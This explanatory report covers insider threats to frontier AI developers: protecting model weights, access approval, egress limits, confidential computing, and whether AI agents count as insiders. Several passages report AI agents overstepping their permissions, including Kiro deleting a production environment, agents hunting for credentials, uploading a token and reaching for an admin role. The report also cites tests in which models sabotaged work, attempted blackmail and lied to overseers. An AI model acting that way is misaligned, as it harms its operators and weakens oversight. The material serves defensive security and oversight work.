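# Built-in software safeguards, regulated access and real-time breach reporting for high-risk AI systems

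## What is being protected, and who counts as an insider?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have to let some of their own people handle things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Engineers move models between machines, researchers change the code that trains them, and contractors test versions that the public never gets. Built-in software safeguards, regulated access and breach reporting let that work continue while making theft, misuse and tampering harder to carry out and easier to notice. Banks and intelligence agencies have long used similar measures. AI developers differ from them because most of the value of a developer's work is in one set of files, which anyone with enough computers can use.

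### What a thief or saboteur could do

Those files contain the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of all the expensive work of building a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights doesn't need the data, know-how and computing power required to rebuild such a model. They need only the computing power to run it, which the report puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, the structure that its designers fix before training begins. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

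A developer cannot take back a model once it has been copied outside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats exfiltration, the copying of protected data out of the environment where it belongs, as different in kind from misuse inside the company, because the developer loses all control. Whoever obtains the model can train away its safety measures, use it for large-scale attacks, or set it to work on building better models. RAND counted at least one such case by 2024, and perhaps two, involving a model that ranked among the best at the time. It relied on news reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

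The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model runs to terabytes, so copying it takes time and shows up in network traffic. Research secrets lack this protection. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can carry it out in their head, and many more people need to know the details of a model's design than need access to its weights. Learning the secret saves a rival research time and gives a saboteur a better idea of where to strike.

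An insider could also sabotage a model without copying it, by poisoning the data it learns from, altering the training code, or corrupting the automated graders that score its answers during training. Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes could carry over from one generation of models to the next and be difficult to detect. Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more as rival countries catch up. A rival with an equally good model has little left to steal but a strong reason to slow its competitor down, and if AI systems are by then doing most AI research, a delay of weeks might decide the race. Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how long a delay would be decisive.

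Developers also keep versions of their models without the safety filters used in the public versions. Researchers call these "helpful-only" models and use them to measure what a model could do in the worst case. An employee with bad intentions could use them as they are, and Delaney and colleagues list bioweapons development and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible uses. Internal models are also often more capable than public ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, for about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

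Many people can have access to an unfiltered model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block conversations about making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had retained and found no evidence of concerning misuse, which is somewhat reassuring, though the search could not cover any transcripts the company had not kept.

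User data is the asset most like what hospitals and banks already guard. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and unreleased products, and anyone who copies those conversations can expose or blackmail them. Developers nonetheless have a reason to keep more of this data, even though doing so creates another target for theft. Anthropic is moving toward 30-day retention for its most capable models because an attack spread over many requests can be detected only by examining the requests together.

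### Kinds of insider

An insider is a person, such as an employee or contractor, who causes harm through their authorised access, on purpose or by mistake. The definition depends on access, so a temporary worker at a data-labelling firm can be an insider, while a member of the developer's own board may lack the access to be one. Some developers now also apply the word to AI agents, because they act on company systems with their own permissions.

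The careless insider means no harm. They paste a password into a shared document, or switch off a check to get a job done and forget to switch it back on. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers looks like a failure of this sort. The malicious insider chooses to do harm, whether for money, from a grievance, out of conviction, or to please a future employer. One example is the Google engineer who, by Thiergart's count, left with more than 500 documents on chip design and was later convicted of stealing trade secrets. The coerced insider acts under pressure from someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service that threatens relatives at home or a criminal gang that has found something embarrassing. Coercion is hard for background checks to catch, because the person may have been honest when hired.

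An outsider with stolen credentials looks like an insider in the logs. The distinction between the two matters mostly for the choice of defence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists hardware security keys among the company's controls, along with a rule that rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Together these make a stolen password nearly useless, but they do very little to stop an employee who uses their own key at an approved computer.

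Real cases can fall between insider and outsider. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a kind of password for programs, that gave access to several models. These included Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for roughly two weeks. The contractors had legitimate access to the platform but were not entitled to the key. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody accessed the weights.

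Anthropic also distinguishes between basic and sophisticated insiders in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's public rules for when a more capable model needs stronger protection. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. The word "sophisticated" is slightly misleading because the distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a highly skilled hacker in the sales department would still be a basic insider.

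Anthropic's policy promised robust controls against basic insiders but left sophisticated insiders out of the scope of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic requires this security standard for some models, including those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic kept the exclusion in its February 2026 risk report, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

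That differs from the reason Anthropic gave in 2025, when it excluded states that specifically target the company, including by compromising an insider, saying that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. Anthropic now concedes that the defences are missing and gives no assurance that a thief would gain little. Some of its controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, still bear directly on the people it leaves out of scope, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop someone determined.

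According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's second risk report again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods from its scope, and stated that no frontier developer currently meets the bar of protecting against them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, sets a target of January 1, 2027 for central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of concerning behaviour by insiders. The roadmap does not change the scope of ASL-3. On November 30 the company delayed its next model by six weeks to work on new protections, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

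### RAND's security levels

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with SL3, a level on a separate scale. RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so that companies and governments could discuss protection in the same terms. A system at a given level can probably withstand a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Example of an attacker whom the system should withstand |
|---|---|
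| SL1 | An amateur trying out widely available hacking tools |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | A leading state's intelligence service on a routine operation |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, with this developer as a top priority |

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats, and its estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinions. The scale also covers only theft and leaves out the integrity of models, so a high level does not show that a developer would notice a saboteur.

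No developer publishes a full account of its security level, and the available estimates come from people who know the industry. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few very advanced ones might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. If both are right, the industry rose about one level in roughly a year.

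The later estimate has a problem, however. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet deal with sophisticated ones. The essay's "broadly" may allow for this. Either way, an SL3 rating does not establish that a company could stop the engineers who work with its weights every day.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since February 24, 2026, opens with recommendations for all developers that go well beyond the company's own practice. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations name SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Including the chief executive is radical because most corporate security assumes that somebody at the top can overrule it.

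### "High-risk" systems and the measures that protect them

"High-risk AI system" has a legal meaning and a security meaning, which only partly overlap. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system is high-risk if people use it for a listed sensitive purpose, such as sorting emergency patients or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. In security policy, a high-risk system is one whose theft or misuse could do grave harm.

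A bank's credit-scoring program is therefore high-risk under the Act, although a thief who copied it would endanger almost nobody. A security officer would consider a frontier model that can break into computers high-risk whatever its purpose. The Act covers such a model mainly in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Delaney and colleagues observe that it does not specify whether the duties for that category extend to use inside the company that developed the model. The legal sense of "high-risk" determines which of the Act's duties fall on a hospital or a bank, while the security sense is the relevant one for a developer deciding how closely to guard a set of weights.

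Delaney and colleagues analyse insider threats by means, motive and opportunity. An insider's means are hard to take away because the model provides them. Most safeguards instead target motive and opportunity, and they fall into three groups.

Software enforces some safeguards by refusing an action unless certain conditions hold. Under multi-party authorisation, for instance, a sensitive action runs only after at least one other person approves it, and an egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. Other safeguards are rules on who gets access, from background checks on employees to conditions in a vendor's contract. The rest deal with detection and reporting. Continuous monitoring records and analyses what users do and raises an alert when something looks suspicious, and a reporting deadline requires the company to tell an authority about an incident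 within a fixed time, usually counted from its discovery.

These measures have different weaknesses. Exemptions can undermine a software control, and a background check covers a person only up to the day it is done. Detection comes after the act, which is a serious limitation when someone copies model weights, because the copies can't be retrieved.

All three families use the principle of least privilege, which means each user gets only the access that the current task needs. For example, an engineer who has to run a model can send it requests through a restricted interface without being able to read or copy the weights. RAND judged that most uses of the weights require no more than this kind of access.

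## How can software decide who touches a model, and when?

People can run a model through a restricted interface, but someone still has to handle the weights directly when a company opens a new data centre or replaces a damaged copy. For that person, least privilege means access to one model, for one job, until the job ends. Anthropic endorsed this idea in July 2023 in *Frontier Model Security*, which describes a design where nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

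### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the steps an engineer would follow to copy a set of weights to a new storage cluster, and OpenAI's published controls cover the rest.

The engineer first proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that never leaves it. A stolen password is nearly useless without the key, and fake login pages fail because the key works only with the genuine site. The key helps less if an attacker already controls the engineer's laptop, because the attacker can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open session.

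Software then looks up the engineer's role. Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs rather than to individuals, so someone in sales can't submit the request. This control weakens when people change teams and keep their old roles, or when a manager defines a role too broadly because the narrow version kept interrupting work. *Standing privileges* are permissions that a person holds all the time, whether or not they need them. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) traces them to the difficulty of updating each employee's access as circumstances change.

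Next the engineer types a reason, which the approver can check and an investigator can later compare with the record. A reason like "debugging" is too vague for either purpose, so this step is useful only if the company requires more detail. It won't stop anyone who can write a plausible reason.

Multi-party authorisation requires a second person to approve access to a model's weights, so one stolen account is not enough to reach them. Anthropic requires this approval at the time of the request, so an earlier approval doesn't count. Two dishonest colleagues can still defeat the rule, as can one dishonest engineer if an honest colleague approves the request without reading it.

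After approval, the engineer gets access that expires automatically, known as just-in-time access. A login stolen on Tuesday won't open the weights if the engineer's grant ended on Monday. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system, in which a service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers named in its policies, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. An eight-hour grant offers little protection if copying the weights takes two hours, and the copying time depends on the egress limit. Renewal can also become a habit, which in effect gives engineers standing privileges again.

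Software records the session. The record can deter a thief and help an investigator, but it doesn't block anything, and it is useless if the engineer can edit it or turn it off. A single setting turned off the filter log on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Access ends automatically when the time runs out. This doesn't affect a copy that has already been taken, and it may not stop a background program that the engineer started with its own credentials.

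Google has worked on making such requests unnecessary. Under an approach it calls "Zero Touch", people have no direct access to production, the live systems that serve users. They work through tools that can make only predictable, controlled changes. The engineer in the example would use a tool to move the weights without ever handling them directly. The company then has to trust the tool, and somebody can change its code.

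### Signed changes and permitted programs

An insider without access to model weights may still be able to edit a program that has it. Anthropic therefore added controls on the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, a designated team owns each critical part of the code, and every commit (a saved change) must be cryptographically signed. The signature ties the change to the holder of a particular key and reveals any later alteration, which prevents an intruder from submitting code under someone else's name. Reviews have to catch any malicious changes that insiders sign with their own keys.

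An attacker who controls the build system, which turns reviewed code into the program that runs, can also add code that nobody reviewed. Anthropic checks signatures in its build pipeline using SLSA (Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for recording how software was built. In 2023 Anthropic argued that developers could apply the same standard to models, since producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software. A company could then trace a deployed model back to its developer through a chain of custody.

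Attackers can also get in through employees' laptops. Anthropic lets these laptops start only programs on an approved list, a technique called binary allowlisting. It claims no more than that this blocks "less sophisticated malware", which seems right, because the list can't control what an approved program does once it is running. Some approved programs, such as the Python interpreter, will run any script a user gives them. The same weakness appears in the rules people write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Almost half of its command-line users had written their own rules for what it may run without asking, and many of those rules allowed a whole interpreter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

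### What the developers say they have in place

Anthropic's account is the most detailed. The company reports more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and requires equivalent measures from partners that host its models, including role-based access and multi-person code review. In 2023 it recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, but its 2025 report describes that control for access to weights, which is a narrower commitment. The same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work. Anthropic doesn't say how many exceptions there were or who had them, which an outsider would need to know to judge the other controls.

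OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of access controls for protecting unreleased weights. It doesn't specify how many people must approve access or how long a grant lasts. For staff who reach the model's parameters through an interface, OpenAI promises regular access reviews but says only that granting access "may be monitored and logged".

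In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security on its research systems after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reducing standing privileges, meaning access that does not expire, among the changes. OpenAI had described expiring grants for sensitive resources two years earlier, so standing privileges must have survived elsewhere in its research environment. Companies probably tend to put the strictest rules on the model weights first and get to the surrounding systems later, though an intruder may well start with those systems.

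Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which combines RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The same is largely true of OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, although both companies also cite outside audits.

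Some access rules don't rely on software. In 2025, after reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had copied its models, OpenAI let only approved staff discuss certain projects, and only in designated areas, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns*. This rule protects research secrets, which two-party control over weights doesn't cover. OpenAI has also extended the hardware check to some customers. SecurityBrief US reported that individual members of OpenAI's programme for security researchers had to adopt a hardware-backed passkey by September 1, 2026, or lose access to the company's most advanced cyber models.

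### How much a second approver is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker controls 1 in 500 people at a company, that each person is compromised independently, and that software picks each approver at random. The chance that both the requester and the approver of a given request are compromised is then 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000.

When 1 in 500 people is compromised, requiring a second approver cuts the risk 500-fold only if honest approvers read every request and recognise every bad one. Let *p* be the share of compromised people and *w* the share of requests that honest approvers approve without reading. The chance that a given request is malicious and succeeds is *p* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*). If honest approvers approve half of all requests unread, this chance is about 1 in 1,000, half of what it would be without a second approver.

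Real approvers may do worse than that. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The illustrative risk would be 1 in 580 if approvers of weight access refused as often as the average tester, and 1 in 530 if they refused as often as testers did after fifty or more requests.

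The testers had less reason to be suspicious than staff at a frontier developer would, because they weren't guarding their own employer's systems and because a request for model weights is rarer and more alarming than one more command. Anthropic also used the study to justify a product change that removes most of these prompts. But the decline with repetition probably applies to other approvers too. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention when questions are less frequent and more substantial.

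By the same formula, a company reduces risk more by getting approvers to read requests than by having fewer compromised approvers. Halving the number of compromised approvers only lowers the risk from 1 in 998 to 1 in 999, while cutting the share of unread requests from a half to a tenth lowers it to about 1 in 4,900. Approvers should therefore see few requests and know enough about the work to tell whether anybody needs to move the weights. The company can measure their attention by planting bad requests from time to time, as the study did.

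The person requesting access shouldn't choose who approves it, because a thief would pick an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. A refusal should also alert the security team, because otherwise a thief can keep asking. If each request has a 50% chance of approval, at least one of three will be approved seven times out of eight.

The least reliable assumption is that approvers act independently. One intelligence service might recruit two members of the same team, and a manager can pressure a subordinate. An approver from another department avoids both problems but is less likely to understand the request. For something as valuable as model weights, it may be worth asking for one approver from the same team and one from another department.

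### Emergency access

A system can fail when the approver is asleep or the approval software is down, so companies keep a way around the normal checks, called break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm. Hoop.dev's *Mastering Access in Tech Management*, a guide from a seller of access software, recommends that this access be temporary, that software log every use and raise an alert, and that the company decide in advance who may use it and when.

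An insider can fake or cause an emergency, and the alert then reaches the security team during or after the copying. That may be tolerable for a broken billing system, which engineers can restore, but they can't make copied weights secret again. It makes sense to let engineers with emergency access restart or shut down a service that uses the weights, but to keep the two-person rule for reading or copying them, since few emergencies require taking a copy of a model off site. The approval system also has to keep working during an outage, and Google lists resilient multi-party approval among the requirements of its Zero Touch approach.

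### When the user is an AI agent

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division was using Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, when one region lost a service that shows customers their cloud costs. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Kiro had inherited the engineer's broad access and decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A human engineer would normally have needed a colleague's approval for such a change, but Kiro's actions didn't trigger that requirement. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the interruption user error. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

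Whichever account is right, the agent was working with permissions the company had set for a person. A person with too much access usually leaves most of it unused, but an agent may try whatever seems to help with its task. Anthropic's internal incident log has several examples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Another agent, which an employee had asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

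When an agent works under an employee's login, the logs can't show which of them did what. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes access tokens that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the general principle "traceable identity". Each agent would have a verifiable identifier and credentials that cover a stated scope, expire, and can't be transferred to another agent. The company would check the agent again whenever its underlying model changed, which is sensible because the new model may behave differently.

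Companies already give automated programs their own identities, called service accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against reusing these accounts for AI agents, because developers tend to give them long-lived credentials and permanent permissions that nobody reviews. It recommends identities that remain valid for minutes and renew automatically.

Agents also pass work to other agents, which could end up with more permissions than the first agent had. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys tokens that prevent this cryptographically. An agent can remove permissions from a token before passing it on, but can't add any. Other designs leave the credentials with an intermediary that makes the request on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has a token it could upload.

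The proposals differ on how much of a user's access an agent should inherit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would let an employee's assistant reuse the employee's rights to read documents, within a limited delegation and with a faithful record, so that the company does not have to write all its rules twice. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, want agents to have short-lived identities with permissions for one task rather than the user's full set. Inheritance seems reasonable for reading ordinary documents, but for model weights it would undo the procedure above, because the second person approved a particular engineer for a particular reason, not whatever software the engineer was running.

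Current practice falls well short of these proposals. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

### Can an agent be the second approver?

Gekker and colleagues argue that multi-party authorisation gives weaker protection when one AI agent reviews another's actions. The method works because two people know different things and make different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the same planted instruction may fool both. In the illustrative example, if the reviewer always fails when the requester does, the risk goes back to 1 in 500. They recommend human review, hardware limits or mathematical proof instead. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents,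 but the point about shared errors doesn't depend on that.

People are poor reviewers too. In Anthropic's study, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. To make the classifier less dependent on the agent it checks, Anthropic lets it see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the classifier let through 17%, mostly because it mistook an earlier remark by the user for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

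Both positions can be right, because they concern different volumes of work. Nobody can carefully read hundreds of commands a day, so an automated check works better for commands. Requests for weights should be rare enough for a person to read each one, and an automated check can run as well.

### Should companies treat agents as insiders?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that insider-risk programmes should cover AI models. The memorandum is from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. An AI model working on a classified network has authorised access, and American government definitions of insider risk don't require an intent to harm. In controlled tests, models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail, lied to their overseers and secretly obtained tools they weren't supposed to use. But most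 existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover AI models.

The memorandum recommends testing models under adversarial conditions that match their intended use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even from a model that got past both. It acknowledges that a model's behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't establish that it will behave the same way in deployment.

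The idea has support in the industry. Google DeepMind treats its own agents as insider threats and gives them permissions based on their verified behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that companies should treat some models as insider risk and give every agent its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

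The case against calling an agent an insider is that it is a tool, and the label draws attention away from the person who gave it too much access. Amazon made this case after the Kiro incident. A spokesperson told The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and the company maintains that any developer tool, or a person typing by hand, could have caused the same problem. Anthropic also wrote, when it introduced its classifier, that it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The incidents it recorded came from agents that went too far in trying to finish the task.

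Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Background checks screen people for debts and grievances, and the threat of prison deters some thieves, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, says that "AI is systematically different from humans", and agents might act much faster and on a larger scale than a rogue employee. A company can also test a model thousands of times before giving it any access, which no employee would accept, but any flaw the tests miss will be present in every copy of the model.

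The disagreement over whether agents are tools or insiders matters less for access control than it seems. After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, as a company worried about insiders would also do. Once every role is correct, the problem is solved if agents are only tools. But if they resemble insiders, an agent can still do harm with permissions it properly holds, and Anthropic's overeager agents suggest that this can happen without hostile intent.

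## How can software stop model weights from being copied out?

An approver can check whether a job needs the model weights, but can't control what the engineer does after getting access. An engineer who is rightly given access to move a model to a new data centre could send a second copy somewhere else in the same session. The developer can still limit how much data anyone can send out of the data centre, or make the files useless anywhere else.

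### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps outgoing data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the size of model weights may make them much easier to secure than most secrets. An egress limit does little to protect a password or a customer list, which is small enough to fit under any cap a working company could tolerate.

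A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending one takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

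The lower cap gives the company time to notice a theft. If its security team takes two days to spot an unusual transfer, a thief copying at 1 gigabit per second will have taken the whole model long before then. At 10 megabits per second, the thief will have about 216 gigabytes, roughly a fifth of the model, and generally can't run it without the rest. The cap still depends on good monitoring, because a thief who goes unnoticed for ten days can copy the whole model.

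A company can also cap the total amount of data that leaves a data centre, which gives a firmer guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Few other security measures would protect the weights from an attacker with complete control of the servers that run the model, but according to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a cap would do so in the most favourable case.

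An administrator can change a software setting, so a cap on outgoing data is safer in a separate device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level on RAND's security scale, calls for hardware that limits the flow of data out of the enclosure where the weights are kept. This limit is meant as the backstop for cases where every other control has failed or nobody has detected the theft.

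In May 2025, Anthropic introduced egress controls, which limit how fast data can leave a network. It called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures, and didn't claim they could already stop a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits also made the company work out where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect problems.

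### What weakens an egress limit

An upload cap has to be high enough to let customers' responses through. If a popular model produces 250 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, it sends out about a terabyte of text a day, or an average of about 93 megabits per second. A cap that allowed this would also let a thief who took over the whole connection copy a terabyte of weights in a day. According to a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, it is reasonably likely that a developer's most capable model sends out about as much data in normal commercial use as its weights contain.

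The thief would still have to displace most of the legitimate traffic to work that fast, and customers would complain. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests compressing the model's answers and lowering the cap to match, because ordinary language contains much more repetition than weights do. If compression shrank the text in the example tenfold, the cap could fall to about 9 megabits per second and the theft would take ten days instead of one. The paper also sketches a stricter design, in which the most capable model only answers questions from a weaker model, using very few bits, and the weaker model writes the full reply for the customer.

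Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclosure. They call for other controls where it isn't. They also suggest processing more of the data inside the enclosure, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer out.

A company can also check the content of outgoing data. Under the "one-in-one-out" policy in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), every message leaving the server must match an incoming request. The paper mainly proposes recomputing the responses to check whether the model would really have produced them. Later work made such checks more practical by keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, even if the company checks after every response. But a server has to send responses to be useful, and *Anytime-valid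 detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that checking can limit leaks through those responses but not eliminate them. The remaining leak may be too slow to copy out a whole model but still fast enough for a small secret such as a password.

Smaller models get less protection, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A cap that a company chose for its largest model could be far too loose for a smaller one that is nearly as capable, so the company needs to set a separate cap for each model.

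Developers also keep copies of the weights besides the one that serves customers. During training they regularly save checkpoints, snapshots that let them resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't cover it well. Training often moves so much data between machines inside the data centre that ordinary monitoring tools can't inspect it all. An egress limit protects these copies only if every checkpoint and backup stays behind it.

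*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* lists the two ways weights can leave, over a network connection or on a physical object such as a hard drive. A cap on network traffic limits only the first. A strict cap even increases physical transfers, because Thiergart and colleagues would have companies move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. They admit that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

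An engineer moving a model to a new data centre therefore remains a problem, because the entire model has to be sent out and the company must either lift the cap or hand over a drive. It is safer if the engineer carries only an encrypted copy and never has the key.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Companies have long encrypted files in storage and on the network. A computer has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, however, and an administrator of an ordinary machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate or encrypt data even while the machine is processing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a finished model this way:

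1. The developer encrypts the weights. Anyone who copies the file from storage gets data they can't read.
2. Engineers write a small program that loads and runs the model. They compute a "measurement" of it, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The cloud company's machine starts the program inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware keeps the enclave's memory out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and disables the debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside.
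4. The hardware produces a signed statement of the program's measurement, together with a temporary public key from the enclave. This step is called attestation.
5. A separate key-management service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, answers requests, and sends out only the answers.

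An engineer can then install, restart or move the model without reading its weights. If they copy the encrypted file to their own computer, the key-management service won't release the key, because that computer can't prove it is running the approved program in a genuine enclave. This addresses the weakness of approval, because engineers approved to do the job can no longer see the weights.

A thief can keep a stolen encrypted file until somebody breaks the encryption or obtains the key, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". An egress limit is therefore still worth having when the weights are encrypted, though it can't protect the key, which is too small for the limit to stop.

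### Whom the developer still has to trust

The design shifts trust from the people who run the machines to a smaller group, most importantly those who control the key-management service. Anyone who can edit that service's rules can add themselves to the list of approved recipients and decrypt the model. The natural safeguard is to require two people to approve any change to the rules. This reintroduces the approval system at a different point, where requests should be much rarer.

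Where the service runs also matters. The cloud company's own service is the easiest choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using it essentially gives the cloud company access to the key, which defeats much of the purpose. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, though securing it is difficult. It can also generate and keep the key inside an enclave, which RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require. For especially dangerous models, the developer could keep the service disconnected except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

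The developer also depends on the people who write and build the enclave program, because attestation shows only that the approved program is running. If a programmer hid a leak in the program and the reviewers missed it, the leaking version would still pass attestation. Several parties can each build the program from the published source code and compare the results. This would catch tampering during the build but not a flaw in the source code, so someone still has to read the code. The developer must also withdraw key access from old versions of the program once it finds flaws in them.

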